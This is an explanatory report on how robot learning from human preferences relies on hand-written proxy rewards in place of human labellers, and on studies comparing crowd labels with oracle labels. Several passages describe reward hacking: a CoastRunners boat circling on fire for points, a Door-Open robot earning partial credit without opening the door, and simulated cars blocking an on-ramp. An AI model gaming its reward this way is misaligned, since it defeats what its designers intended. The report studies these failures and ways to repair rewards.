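# Proxy rewards and real human feedback in robot learning

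## How robots learn from preferences, and where the proxy reward comes in

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot, or another artificial agent, from comparisons of its behaviour. A teacher watches two short clips and picks the better one. Software fits a reward function to many such choices, and the robot then learns by trial and error to maximise that reward. The method suits tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but would struggle to demonstrate it or write it as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to deep neural networks and to simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and later work on robots largely follows its design.

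In many of these experiments, though, a program chooses between the clips, using a reward function that a researcher wrote by hand. The learning algorithm treats each choice as if a person had made it. The hand-written function is called a proxy reward because it takes the place of human judgement.

### The training loop

Walker is a simulated two-legged robot whose task is to move to the right. At every time step, its controller receives an observation, such as the angles and speeds of the joints, and sends back an action, the torques to apply. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment also supplies a reward at each step, a number that for Walker might grow with forward speed. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards weighted slightly less. A segment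 is a short recorded sequence of states and actions. In the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a segment lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task.

Preference-based training replaces the supplied reward with a loop. Walker starts with a random policy, which produces the first segments. The algorithm then draws many candidate pairs of segments and chooses which to ask about. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the answers so far and kept the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, about one candidate in ten. They called this rule a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

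The teacher then compares the two clips. For Walker, contractors were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right or, if the two were nearly tied, the one in which the centre was higher. They could also click "tie", which the software stored as half a vote for each clip, or "can't tell", which removed the pair from the data. A small neural network, the reward model, is then refitted to all the answers, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the rewards it predicts. The improved policy produces new segments, and the teacher is asked questions less often as training continues.

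People need to be asked questions throughout training because the robot's behaviour changes, and the early answers may not cover what it does later. When Christiano and colleagues asked all their questions at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, one resulting agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same volley over and over.

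The reward model also changes as it learns, so rewards computed earlier no longer match it. *PEBBLE* (2021), a widely used method by Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel, recomputes the rewards for all the robot's past experience whenever the reward model changes, so that old experience stays usable. It also has the robot explore by itself before a teacher is first asked to compare clips, because a teacher can convey little by comparing two clips of random movement.

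### From answers to a reward function

Fitting a reward model requires an assumption about how answers arise from rewards, in other words a human model. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo system for rating chess players. Write $R(\sigma)$ for the partial return of a segment, the sum of the rewards collected within it. The probability that the teacher prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is then

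$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\beta R(\sigma^1)}+e^{\beta R(\sigma^2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,[R(\sigma^1)-R(\sigma^2)]}}$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the modelled teacher picks the higher-scoring segment. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for these methods, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out that the teacher chooses at random when $\beta=0$ and becomes perfectly consistent as $\beta$ grows without limit. Whether any value of $\beta$ describes real people is an empirical question.

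Suppose two clips of Walker have summed rewards of 12 and 10, and $\beta=1$. The difference is 2, so the model predicts that the first clip is preferred with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. With $\beta=0.1$ the same pair gives 0.55, which is close to chance. The probability depends only on $\beta$ times the difference, so sums of 112 and 110 would also give 0.88, as would sums of 6 and 5 with $\beta=2$. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero point of a reward function, or its scale separately from $\beta$. Christiano and colleagues left $\beta$ out of their formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, and rescaled the learned rewards to a standard size before training the policy on them.

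Training the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the answers on record become probable. The usual measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

$$L=-\big[\,y\,\log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)+(1-y)\,\log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\,\big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the teacher chose segment 1, 0 if the teacher chose segment 2, and 0.5 for a tie, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. In the Walker example, a label that agrees with the reward model gives a loss of $-\log 0.88$, or 0.13, while a label for the other clip gives a loss of $-\log 0.12$, or 2.13. The slope of the loss with respect to the reward difference is $P-y$ when $\beta=1$, so its size is 0.88 for the disagreeing label and 0.12 for the agreeing one. An unexpected answer therefore has about seven times as much influence on the model as an expected one, which helps when the model is wrong but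 does harm when the answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming that the teacher answers at random 10% of the time. The modelled probability of any label is then at least 0.05, so the loss on a single comparison cannot exceed 3.0.

### The oracle teacher and the two jobs of the proxy reward

The teacher does not have to be human. An oracle teacher is a program that sums the proxy reward over each segment and always prefers the segment with the higher total. Shown the clips worth 12 and 10, it always picks the first, whereas a modelled person with $\beta=1$ would pick the second in 12% of cases. It would also always pick a clip worth 10.01 over one worth 10. The robot still receives only one answer per pair and has no access to the proxy reward, so the learning problem has the same form.

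In such an experiment, researchers use the proxy reward to produce the labels and usually also to score the trained robot. Once the policy has learned from the reward model, they run it and add up the proxy reward it receives. Lee and colleagues divide this total by the total for a policy trained directly on the proxy reward to get the normalised return. If the directly trained policy scores 1,000 points and the one trained on preferences scores 800, the normalised return is 0.8. The ratio can exceed 1. With 1,400 computed labels, the simulated robots of Christiano and colleagues did slightly better than with the task reward itself, perhaps because the learned reward also rewarded behaviour that tends to come just before success. For tasks such as pressing a button or opening a drawer, researchers often replace the total with a success rate, which is also measured with a hand-written test.

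A study can train a robot on human labels and still score it with the task's own reward. Christiano and colleagues did this in their benchmark runs with human labels. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) did too, with eight people rating single clips instead of comparing pairs. These people often gave different ratings to clips with similar environment returns, so a robot that followed their ratings closely could score lower on the environment's reward. People have to do both the labelling and the scoring when a task has no reward function. Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper, a one-legged robot, to do backflips from 900 of their own answers, given in under an hour, and judged the outcome by watching it.

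When one function does both jobs, a high score means that the algorithm recovered a known function from comparisons, which is a demanding test if there are few answers. The score doesn't show whether the function resembles what a person would want from the robot, because the experiment treats the function as correct by definition. Papers reflect this by calling it the "true", "ground-truth" or "environment" reward.

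Researchers sometimes adjust the reward function to bring it closer to a human observer's judgement. Christiano and colleagues removed the robot tasks' standard penalty for large torques, which nobody can see in a video. They also stopped the simulator from ending an episode when the robot fell over and added a penalty to the reward instead, because the early ending would have revealed information about the task that didn't come from the teacher's answers.

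"Proxy reward" also commonly means a designer's imperfect statement of a task. *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2025) recounts the standard example, the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent was meant to finish the race quickly, but it collected the most reward by circling on the spot, on fire and crashing into other boats. It had trained directly on a faulty reward and exploited the fault. Preference-based learning is partly a response to such failures, which makes the shared name awkward. In this report, a proxy reward stands in for a person who answers questions, even if it states the task perfectly. The same function can be a proxy in both senses. For example, a reward for forward speed can stand in for a person's answers and also omit something that people care about in a walk.

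### Why researchers make the substitution

A single training run with human feedback is affordable. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors took an average of 3 to 5 seconds per question, so the 700 answers for one robot task took less than an hour. For the Atari games, the researchers estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for computing.

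Human labelling takes so much time because experiments have to be repeated. Muslimani and Taylor tested eight variants of preference-based algorithms on four simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with five runs of each and between 48 and 500 answers per run. That comes to about 34,000 answers, or 28 to 47 hours of unbroken labelling at the contractors' speed. Real sessions are much slower. In the same paper's study with people, each participant gave 80 or 96 answers in a session of 60 to 90 minutes, including instructions and practice. At that pace, the simulated comparison would have taken more than 350 hours. The labelling would also have to be redone after any change to an algorithm that affected which clips the robot produced. Lee and colleagues say they left people out of B-Pref because human input is too slow for trying out candidate algorithms.

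A program is also repeatable, so a researcher can hold the teacher fixed and vary the algorithm, or the reverse. For each robot task, Christiano and colleagues averaged five runs with computed labels but had only one run with human labels. One contractor did not follow the labelling schedule, which caused a visible irregularity in the Hopper results.

Simulated preferences also give researchers a known right answer. A person's reward function, if there is such a thing, can't be inspected, so a researcher who learns one from human answers has nothing to check it against. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies learning from several experts, some of whom may be careless or hostile. Its experiments rely on artificial preferences, for which both the correct ranking and each expert's type are known. Reliable experts have $\beta=1$, noisy ones $\beta=0$ and adversarial ones $\beta=-1$, which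 in the Walker example would mean choosing the better clip only 12% of the time. With real volunteers, nobody could be certain which ones the algorithm had identified correctly. The drawback is that the learner in these experiments fits a reward of exactly the same mathematical form as the one behind the answers, which can't be guaranteed with human teachers.

### How common the substitution is

In the best available count, Muslimani and Taylor reviewed 45 preference-learning studies published between 2012 and 2024 and found that fewer than half tested the proposed algorithm with people other than its authors. Kharyal and colleagues repeat the figure and call the gap alarming.

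The table behind the figure lists 22 papers with outside participants and 23 without, which is 49%. One paper, by Metcalf and colleagues from 2023, appears in both groups. Counting it once leaves 44 papers and a share of either 48% or exactly half, so "about half" is the safer description. A paper whose authors answered the questions themselves counts as having no human participants, as does a paper that involved no person at all. The sample leaves out work on language models, purely theoretical papers and papers available only as preprints. Muslimani and Taylor found the papers by keyword search and by following citations to well-known papers, among them *PEBBLE* and the paper by Christiano and colleagues, so the sample represents the field reasonably well but is not complete.

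The human studies in the table vary a good deal in how much they relied on people. Eighteen of the 22 report how many participants they had, from 4 to 143 with a median of 19. Only 41% of the 22 included non-experts, and the reviewers judged that none described its participants' backgrounds in enough detail. A paper can also count as a human study when most of its evidence comes from a program. Christiano and colleagues' paper is counted as one, although it used computed labels in all the experiments that tested which parts of its method mattered. Muslimani and Taylor's own paper reports 36 comparisons with simulated teachers across nine tasks, and a study with 16 people on two tasks chosen because a few dozen answers were enough to solve them.

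The practice has continued since the review closed. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), the learner compares imagined trajectories. The task's reward function does not directly apply to these, so the experimenters fitted another function to the ranking that the original reward produced and used it to generate the labels. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses a scripted labeller to simulate many users with different preferences, and corrupts some of its answers to make them more realistic. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls access to an oracle a limiting assumption, and addresses it with a simulated teacher that errs more often when two clips look alike.

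## What changes when people replace the computed labels

To compare human and computed labels, researchers train the same algorithm on the same task twice, once with people answering and once with an oracle teacher. They can then measure label matching, which is the share of pairs on which the human and the oracle agree, and the return on the proxy reward, which shows how well the trained robot does by the hand-written standard. Label matching does not always predict the return. Many disagreements about nearly equal clips may do little harm, while a consistent disagreement about one feature, such as posture, can change the robot's whole behaviour.

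### The first comparisons

Christiano and colleagues made an early comparison in 2017 on eight simulated robot tasks. For each task, they trained one robot on 700 human labels and others on 350, 700 or 1,400 computed labels. Depending on the task, 700 human labels were about as useful as 350 to 700 computed ones.

Ant, a four-legged robot, was an exception because it learned clearly better from people. The contractors were told to prefer the robot that was standing upright or, failing that, the one whose centre was higher. They were to consider speed only when both robots were upright or neither was. The proxy reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped learning less than the contractors' rule did. A program could have applied the same rule, so the result is evidence that the reward function was a poor guide for learning, not that people saw something a formula couldn't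 express.

Christiano and colleagues ran the same comparison on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human labels for each game. The human labels often did about as well as a set of computed labels 40% smaller. The researchers suggested that contractors made mistakes, judged differently from others working on the same run, and labelled at an uneven pace, so some kinds of situation got too many labels. The uneven pace is a scheduling problem and could occur even with perfect judges.

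These results are weak evidence about any single task, because each human result on the robot tasks comes from a single run, and training on learned rewards varied more from run to run than ordinary reinforcement learning. People who were new to the environments and the algorithm labelled only six of the eight tasks. For lack of time, one author labelled the other two, Reacher (a robot arm that must touch a target) and Cheetah (a running robot).

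Five years later, Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, tried to make human teaching practical by asking fewer questions. They first trained the reward model on computed comparisons from ten earlier tasks, and it then needed about a twentieth as many answers on a new task. Like Christiano and colleagues, they asked about the pairs of clips on which their reward models disagreed most. An oracle answers these questions as easily as any others, but to the person who replaced it, the two clips often looked identical. Hejna and Sadigh let users skip these questions, chose more of the pairs at random, and gave the robot more training time between sessions so that its behaviour would change more.

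Their main human results came from a single expert, but they also compared four users on a version of Reacher. Each user gave 48 answers for each policy, and the researchers checked afterwards how many agreed with the task reward. Their method performed well when at least 36 of the 48 answers (75%) agreed, and performance declined below that. Because there were only four users, all familiar with robot learning, the 75% figure is a rough indication at best. It also assumes that the task reward was right whenever a user disagreed with it.

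### A crowd against the oracle

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed comparison so far in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*. They taught the simulated Walker robot to stand, walk and run, using the DeepMind Control Suite's task rewards as the proxy. For each task, they trained one policy directly on the proxy reward, one on an oracle's labels and one on human labels.

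Feedback came in ten rounds, 20,000 training steps apart. In each round the algorithm picked 200 pairs of clips, and 50 people judged every pair after reading a description of the task. They could choose either clip, call the pair a tie, or say they could not tell. The most common answer became the label, but the researchers dropped pairs for which that answer was "cannot tell", at most 27 per round. They then drew 100 of the remaining labels to train the reward model, and repeated the whole procedure with ten different random draws. After the last round, at step 190,000, the robot trained without new feedback until step 500,000.

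The study collected about 280,000 judgements from 2,033 people in 46 countries, an average of 138 each. Because each label combines 50 opinions, the labels are much more consistent than those in most experiments, where a single person answers. If each person independently picked the higher-scoring clip 60% of the time, a majority of 50 would pick it about 90% of the time. The study therefore mostly shows where people as a group depart from the reward function, with little of the careless or idiosyncratic error that a single teacher would add.

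The table gives the main results, with returns normalised so that 1 matches direct training on the proxy reward.

| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round: human labels matching the oracle's | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| First round: normalised return, human labels | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| First round: normalised return, computed labels | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Up to the last round: human labels | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
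| Up to the last round: computed labels | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round: human labels | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round: computed labels | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The first round gives the cleanest comparison because the robot had explored without any information about its task. People and the oracle therefore judged the same clips, and any difference between the resulting robots comes from the labels. After 20,000 training steps, the robots trained on people's labels outperformed those trained on the oracle's on all three tasks. Yet people had agreed with the oracle on only 58% to 75% of pairs, at or below the level where Hejna and Sadigh saw performance fall.

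Ties in the human labels lower the match rates. The oracle never reported a tie in this round, because no two clips had exactly the same total reward, so every tie that people gave counts as a mismatch. If 20% of the human labels for running had been ties, for example, the match rate among the rest would have been 0.58/0.80, or about 73%. The figure of 1.01 for running is also less impressive than it looks, because a robot trained directly on the running reward had learned little by that stage and was easy to match.

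Metcalf and colleagues think that the ties gave people their early advantage. At the start of training, most pairs show two robots flailing, and an oracle still labels one as better, perhaps because of a tiny difference in reward. The usual loss function ignores the size of that difference. If the reward model rates both clips equally, a label favoring one clip pushes their scores apart, whereas a tie leaves them unchanged.

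One of their experiments gives this idea some support. Robots trained on the 100 first-round pairs with the most crowd agreement had normalised returns of 0.55 for standing, 0.56 for walking and 1.08 for running, compared with 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01 for robots trained on 100 random pairs. Leaving out the contested pairs removed people's advantage over the oracle on standing and walking. It may also have narrowed the range of behaviour the reward model could learn from, which would have the same effect. The 100 pairs with the least agreement gave the worst results on every task, so disagreement among annotators is not useful in itself. A more direct test would let the program give ties, as the "Equal" teacher described in *RIME* (2024) does when two returns are close. Metcalf and colleagues used only the oracle.

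### Why human labels fell behind later

Up to the last round of feedback, the two kinds of label gave almost the same average returns. After that, the human-taught robots had lower returns than the oracle-taught robots, by 36% on standing and 12% on walking and running. The gap on running is 0.07, only slightly larger than the reported spread of 0.03 to 0.05, so the differences are clear only on standing and walking.

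Metcalf and colleagues explain the gap by difficulty. As the robot gets closer to the target behaviour, they argue, the clips become harder for people to tell apart, and people can no longer guide it as precisely as the oracle can. But their own data on agreement between annotators point the other way. They measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

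Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Across the three tasks, it rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If people agreed 40% of the time by chance, that would be a rise in agreement from 46% to 67%. People who find a comparison hard would probably disagree more or call more ties. Elsewhere in the same paper, Metcalf and colleagues conclude from these figures that the comparisons may become easier, because more pairs contain one clip that is plainly better.

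The results for the separate tasks also fit the difficulty explanation poorly. On standing, ties became steadily rarer and people agreed strongly on most pairs by the eighth round, yet this was the task where the human-taught robots fell furthest behind. On walking and running, ties were still about as common as preferences in the last round, so difficulty may have played some part, but the gaps were much smaller. The mismatch between people and the oracle grew in the last two rounds only for walking, and shrank slightly for standing and running.

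A better explanation for standing is that people agreed on a standard that differed from the reward function's. Over the whole of training, the human labels for standing matched the oracle's least often, even though the annotators came to agree strongly. A majority of 50 removes most random mistakes, so the remaining mismatch probably reflected a shared judgement. The researchers scored every robot by the same function that had produced the computed labels, so any such departure counted against the human-taught robot, whether or not people would like the result.

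The timing of the gap suggests another cause, which may act alongside this one. During the feedback rounds, new answers kept correcting the reward model as the robot's behaviour changed. For the remaining 310,000 steps, the reward model stayed fixed while the policy went on maximising it. If the model was slightly wrong about behaviour it had not been trained on, it could then lead the policy further and further from the proxy reward. Metcalf and colleagues make a similar point, that the reward functions learned from the crowd generalised less well to behaviour close to the target. The study included neither further rounds of feedback, which would show whether the gap closes, nor a vote on the finished robots, which would show whether people regard it as a gap at all.

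Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Foresight*, returned to the comparison with 18 users, studying how human and simulated teachers choose between clips and how the resulting agents behave. The study was between-subjects, meaning each person took part in only one condition. With such small groups, one or two unusual teachers could produce or hide a difference, so a study of this size can establish only large effects. Liu and colleagues also point out that there is no simulated teacher for a real task that nobody has yet solved, which limits what any such comparison can cover.

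### Whether the better algorithm stays better

Metcalf and colleagues say their results justify using computed labels to develop algorithms and to test which parts of an algorithm matter. But they warn that conclusions about how well an algorithm performs may not hold when people provide the labels, particularly after the last round of feedback.

If human labels lower every algorithm's score by a similar amount, switching to them would not change which algorithm scores higher. A developer mostly needs that comparison. Someone who plans to use the algorithm needs to know how well the robot will behave, and the computed result would be too optimistic. Metcalf and colleagues tested only one learning algorithm, so their data cannot show whether the ranking stays the same. Testing this requires running at least two algorithms with both computed and human labels.

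Hejna and Sadigh replaced computed labels with human answers on a small scale. With computed labels, their pre-trained method beat PEBBLE when both had few answers to learn from. It also beat PEBBLE with each of the four users on Reacher.

The study of human ratings by Kharyal and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their algorithm, R4, learns from ratings of single clips by comparing the order of the ratings with the order of the predicted returns. With ratings computed from the task reward, R4 either learned faster or reached higher returns than an earlier rating-based algorithm on all three tasks. It also did better with ratings from eight human participants, of whom seven rated clips of Reacher and six rated clips of Hopper. On Hopper, the average final return was 1,410 for R4 and 724 for the older algorithm. On Reacher, where returns are negative and values closer to zero are better,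 the averages were −28 and −45.

Kharyal and colleagues also compared R4 trained on human ratings with R4 trained on simulated ratings. The simulated ratings produced slightly better robots. This is a favourable result for the proxy, given how differently people used the scale. They chose how many rating classes to use, from 4 to 12, and some put only a single clip in a class. However, the conditions were easier than in Metcalf and colleagues' study in one respect. People rated a fixed set of prerecorded clips, so their answers could not lead the robot into behaviour that the oracle's robot never tried. Most of the participants also worked in computing, three of them in reinforcement learning.

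In one case the ranking did change. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that generates the situations used in its questions. It generates several possibilities for what the person might want, plans a robot path for each, and alters the surroundings so that the paths differ as much as possible in what they would reveal. The comparison was a simpler method that showed random movements in randomly varied surroundings. On a delivery task in which a robot chooses a route through streets, the random method performed about as well as CRED when simulated users answered the questions. When 25 people answered, CRED was clearly better, with a median correlation between the learned and intended rewards of 0.78, compared with 0.57 for the random method.

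Tung and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the change in ranking. The random routes did not have to reach the destination, so they covered many combinations of terrain and gave a program a lot of information, but people found them hard to make sense of. Participants rated how easy it was to choose between the robot's paths, and across the study's tasks the median was 6 out of 7 for CRED and 4.5 for the random method. The small number of questions may also explain part of the change. Each person answered only six per task, while CRED needed about 16 to learn the delivery task in simulation.

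These few cases suggest that computed labels are safer for some comparisons than for others. R4 and its rival used the same ratings in different ways, and their ranking held when people supplied the ratings. CRED and the random method chose different questions. Every question is equally easy for an oracle, so tests with computed labels don't show the benefit of choosing questions that people can answer. Hejna and Sadigh's look-alike clips illustrate the same problem.

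### How the instructions affect the comparison

How closely people's judgments match a proxy reward also depends on what researchers ask them to do. Researchers can let people judge freely, describe the task to them, or tell them which reward to apply.

Preference-based learning was invented for free judgement, in which people choose whichever clip they think is better. Christiano and colleagues used it to teach Hopper to do backflips and Cheetah to run forward on one leg, the latter with 800 answers in under an hour. A study like this can show that people are able to teach a behaviour that nobody has written down, but it yields no match rate because there are no computed labels to match. If researchers did compare free judgements with an existing reward function, much of the disagreement would reflect different wishes rather than error.

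Most studies that report a comparison give people a task description instead, as Metcalf and colleagues and Kharyal and colleagues did. Muslimani and Taylor went through a written goal and a page of advice with each of their 16 participants. People then know the aim but still have to decide what counts as pursuing it well. A mismatch with the computed labels can mean that they misread the clip, or that they saw it correctly but understood the task differently from the person who wrote the reward function.

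The wording of the task description can settle much of this in advance. For Reacher, Christiano and colleagues' contractors had a rule that being near the target for part of the clip and far away for the rest was worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. An arm that spends half the clip at distance 0 and half at distance 2 has the same average distance as one that stays at distance 1, but its average squared distance is 2 rather than 1. The rule therefore amounts to penalising distance more than proportionally. Without it, some people might well have preferred the arm that reached the target. Participants in Kharyal and colleagues' study had a different rule for a similar task, which ranked a clip in which the arm reached the target once and left again above one in which it never came close.

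Behaviour that looks like a failure of human teaching can also come from the instructions. Metcalf and colleagues noticed that the robot their crowd had taught to walk was running, since both its feet left the ground at the same time. The crowd's instructions, taken from Christiano and colleagues, covered movement to the right and the height of the robot's centre. Neither requires the robot to keep a foot on the ground, so the crowd may have taught what the instructions described.

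Some studies tie people's judgments even more closely to the proxy reward. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) gave five volunteers a task description and showed each clip's return above the clip, for use when they couldn't decide. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gave ten reinforcement learning practitioners a main criterion and a tiebreaker, then counted their mistakes by comparing their choices with the task's "true" reward. This second sample was too small for the researchers to claim statistical significance.

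The CRED study went furthest by telling participants which behaviour to prefer. The robot was to avoid carrying a cup of coffee over electronics on a cluttered table, and to avoid asphalt roads on the delivery task, where participants were also told that crossing grass might use more energy. The researchers wrote a reward function expressing these preferences and measured how well the learned reward correlated with it. On the table task, the median correlation for CRED was 0.97. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), participants also knew the right answer beforehand. They taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate, with a picture of the correct arrangement in front of them.

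When researchers tell people which preference to apply, they can check an algorithm against a known answer while keeping human perception and mistakes in the experiment. A high score then shows that people could apply the preference and that the algorithm could recover it, but it is not evidence that people would have chosen that preference themselves. Tung and colleagues therefore treat departures from it as error, and suggest that a few outlying results on the table task came from participants who had not followed the instructions.

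A participant could follow the instructions perfectly and still disagree with the reward function. In the delivery task, the researchers' weights give each unit of distance a penalty of 6 on asphalt and 3 on grass (1 for the distance itself, plus 5 or 2 for the surface). A detour over grass is therefore worth taking only if it is less than twice as long as the stretch of asphalt it avoids. The instructions, as Tung and colleagues describe them, gave no such limit. A participant who sent the robot on a longer detour to avoid asphalt would have done as asked, but the choice would have counted as wrong under the reward function.

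## What a reward function leaves out of a human judgement

A person who prefers the lower-scoring of two clips may have misjudged them, or may have noticed something that the reward function doesn't measure. Most reward functions for simulated robots measure very little. When Metcalf and colleagues compared a crowd with an oracle on the walking task, the oracle's reward used only three quantities: the height of Walker's torso, how upright it was, and how fast the robot moved. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula:

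$$R=R_{\text{stand}}\cdot\frac{5R_{\text{move}}+1}{6}$$

$R_{\text{stand}}$ equals 1 when the torso is upright and at least 1.2 metres high. $R_{\text{move}}$ rises with speed from 0 at rest to 1 at one metre per second, and stays at 1 above that. An upright robot earns 1/6 of a point per step for standing still and a full point for moving at any speed of at least one metre per second. A run, a limp and a series of hops all earn the same as a walk if the torso stays high and upright. A person watching would notice the limp, as well as any stumble, hard landing or near fall.

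Even the way these three quantities are combined can change which robot an oracle teacher prefers. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, write its own reward for the walking task from the simulator's code, without seeing the official reward. GPT-5 used the same three quantities but added them together, and it lowered the score for speeds above one metre per second as well as below. If two robots have upright torsos at the right height and walk at 0.8 and 1.5 metres per second, they earn 0.83 and 1.00 points per step under the official reward, but 1.73 and 1.14 under GPT-5's. An oracle teacher would therefore prefer the faster robot under the official reward and the slower one under GPT-5's. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5's function as a starting point for learning, not as a teacher, but either function could have stood in for a human teacher in an experiment.

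### A clip that scores higher and looks worse

Window-open is a simulated task in which a robot arm slides a window open by its handle. It belongs to Meta-World, a widely used set of manipulation tasks. The reward depends on two distances, from the handle to its target and from the robot's hand to the handle. Once the hand is on the handle, the formula that Cao and colleagues give reduces to

$$r(d)=\frac{10}{1+9\left(\dfrac{d-0.05}{D}\right)^2}$$

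where $d$ is the distance still to go in metres and $D$ is the distance at the start. Within 5 centimetres of the target, the reward is 10 per step.

Suppose the window starts 20 centimetres from its target and each clip lasts 50 steps. In the first clip, the robot yanks the handle so hard that the frame shakes, gets the window to within 5 centimetres of the target in 20 steps, and holds it there. In the second, it slides the window the same distance smoothly over all 50 steps. The reward averages about 5.1 per step while the window moves at a steady speed, so the first clip earns about 400 points ($20\times5.1+30\times10$) and the second about 255. An oracle always picks the first clip, but a person who pictures glass in the frame may well pick the second.

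The person comparing the clips doesn't have to put a number on roughness, but a designer who adds a penalty for rough handling has to decide how large to make it. To reverse this comparison, the penalty must lower the first clip's score by at least 145 points more than the second's. If it is much larger, the robot may learn that leaving the handle alone is the safest policy.

Cao and colleagues saw people depart from the reward in this way when five volunteers taught a robot the Window-open task. They report that most people preferred the clip with the lower return in comparisons like the ones they illustrate. They support this claim with only a few example pairs. The volunteers had a budget of 400 questions, but the paper does not report how many answers went against the return. The study is therefore evidence that such disagreements happen, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

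The returns were on screen and Cao and colleagues asked people to avoid ties, so some people probably favoured the clip with the higher return. Choices of the other clip are more convincing because people made them with the scores in view. Agreement with the reward is hard to interpret, since a volunteer who couldn't decide may have just picked the higher score.

### When the reward misstates its own task

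A reward function can be a poor measure of even the task it was written for. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, found an example in Door-Open, a Meta-World task. They trained robots on preferences labelled by a critic, a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow an action. Their method, PPL, reached the highest return on Door-Open but opened the door relatively rarely. A rival method, P-IQL, succeeded more often on all four datasets, with success rates of 32% to 59% against 26% to 49% for PPL.

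Cho and colleagues conclude that the robot exploited an imprecisely designed reward. Partial credit is a likely but unproven cause. The Door-Open reward gives points for a partly open door, and the return adds up these points over the whole episode. Suppose one robot quickly pulls the door most of the way open and earns 6 points at each of 250 steps, for a total of 1,500. Another robot earns 1 point per step for 150 steps, then opens the door fully and earns 10 points at each of the remaining 100, for a total of 1,150. The first robot has the higher return even though only the second completed the task.

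An oracle would prefer the first of these two episodes, but a person would probably prefer the second. A study that measured how often human labels match the oracle's would record this as a human disagreement with the "true" reward. The success test is also hand-written, but on this task it matches the instructions more closely than the reward does.

### Repairing a hand-written reward with preferences

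A flawed reward function still contains useful information, and people's comparisons can be used to correct it instead of replacing it. Cao and colleagues do this by adding a learned correction to a designer's first guess. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a more selective version, Preference-Based Reward Repair. The "proxy" in that paper is the designer's own function, called the draft reward here.

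The procedure starts by training a policy on the draft reward. It also needs a reference policy, such as an existing controller or one trained to imitate a few human demonstrations. The reference policy doesn't have to be good. A teacher compares episodes from the two policies. If the trained policy has found a loophole, the reference episode will often look better despite its lower draft score. The software then fits a correction $g$, adds it to the draft reward, trains a new policy on the sum, and repeats the comparison.

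A single comparison does not determine how to correct the draft reward. In one of the test tasks, a fleet of self-driving cars has to keep motorway traffic flowing, and the draft reward is the average speed. The cars learn to block the on-ramp, which keeps other vehicles from merging and slowing the traffic. Suppose the draft reward gives 100 points to an episode with a blocked ramp and 80 to a reference episode that the teacher prefers. The correction could match the teacher's preference by taking more than 20 points from the first episode or by adding more than 20 to the second. Adding points to the reference episode would teach the cars to copy the reference policy, including its mistakes.

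Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore minimise a loss that favours taking points away:

$$L(g)=L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{agree}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]+\lambda_2\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{disagree}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]$$

$\tau$ is a whole episode, $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over it, and $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss for the corrected reward. The second term discourages correcting either episode in a pair that the draft reward already ranks as the teacher does. The third term discourages correcting the preferred episode in a pair that the draft reward ranks wrongly, so most of the correction falls on the rejected one. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink with each round, which lets the method fix a draft that is too harsh as well as one that is too generous.

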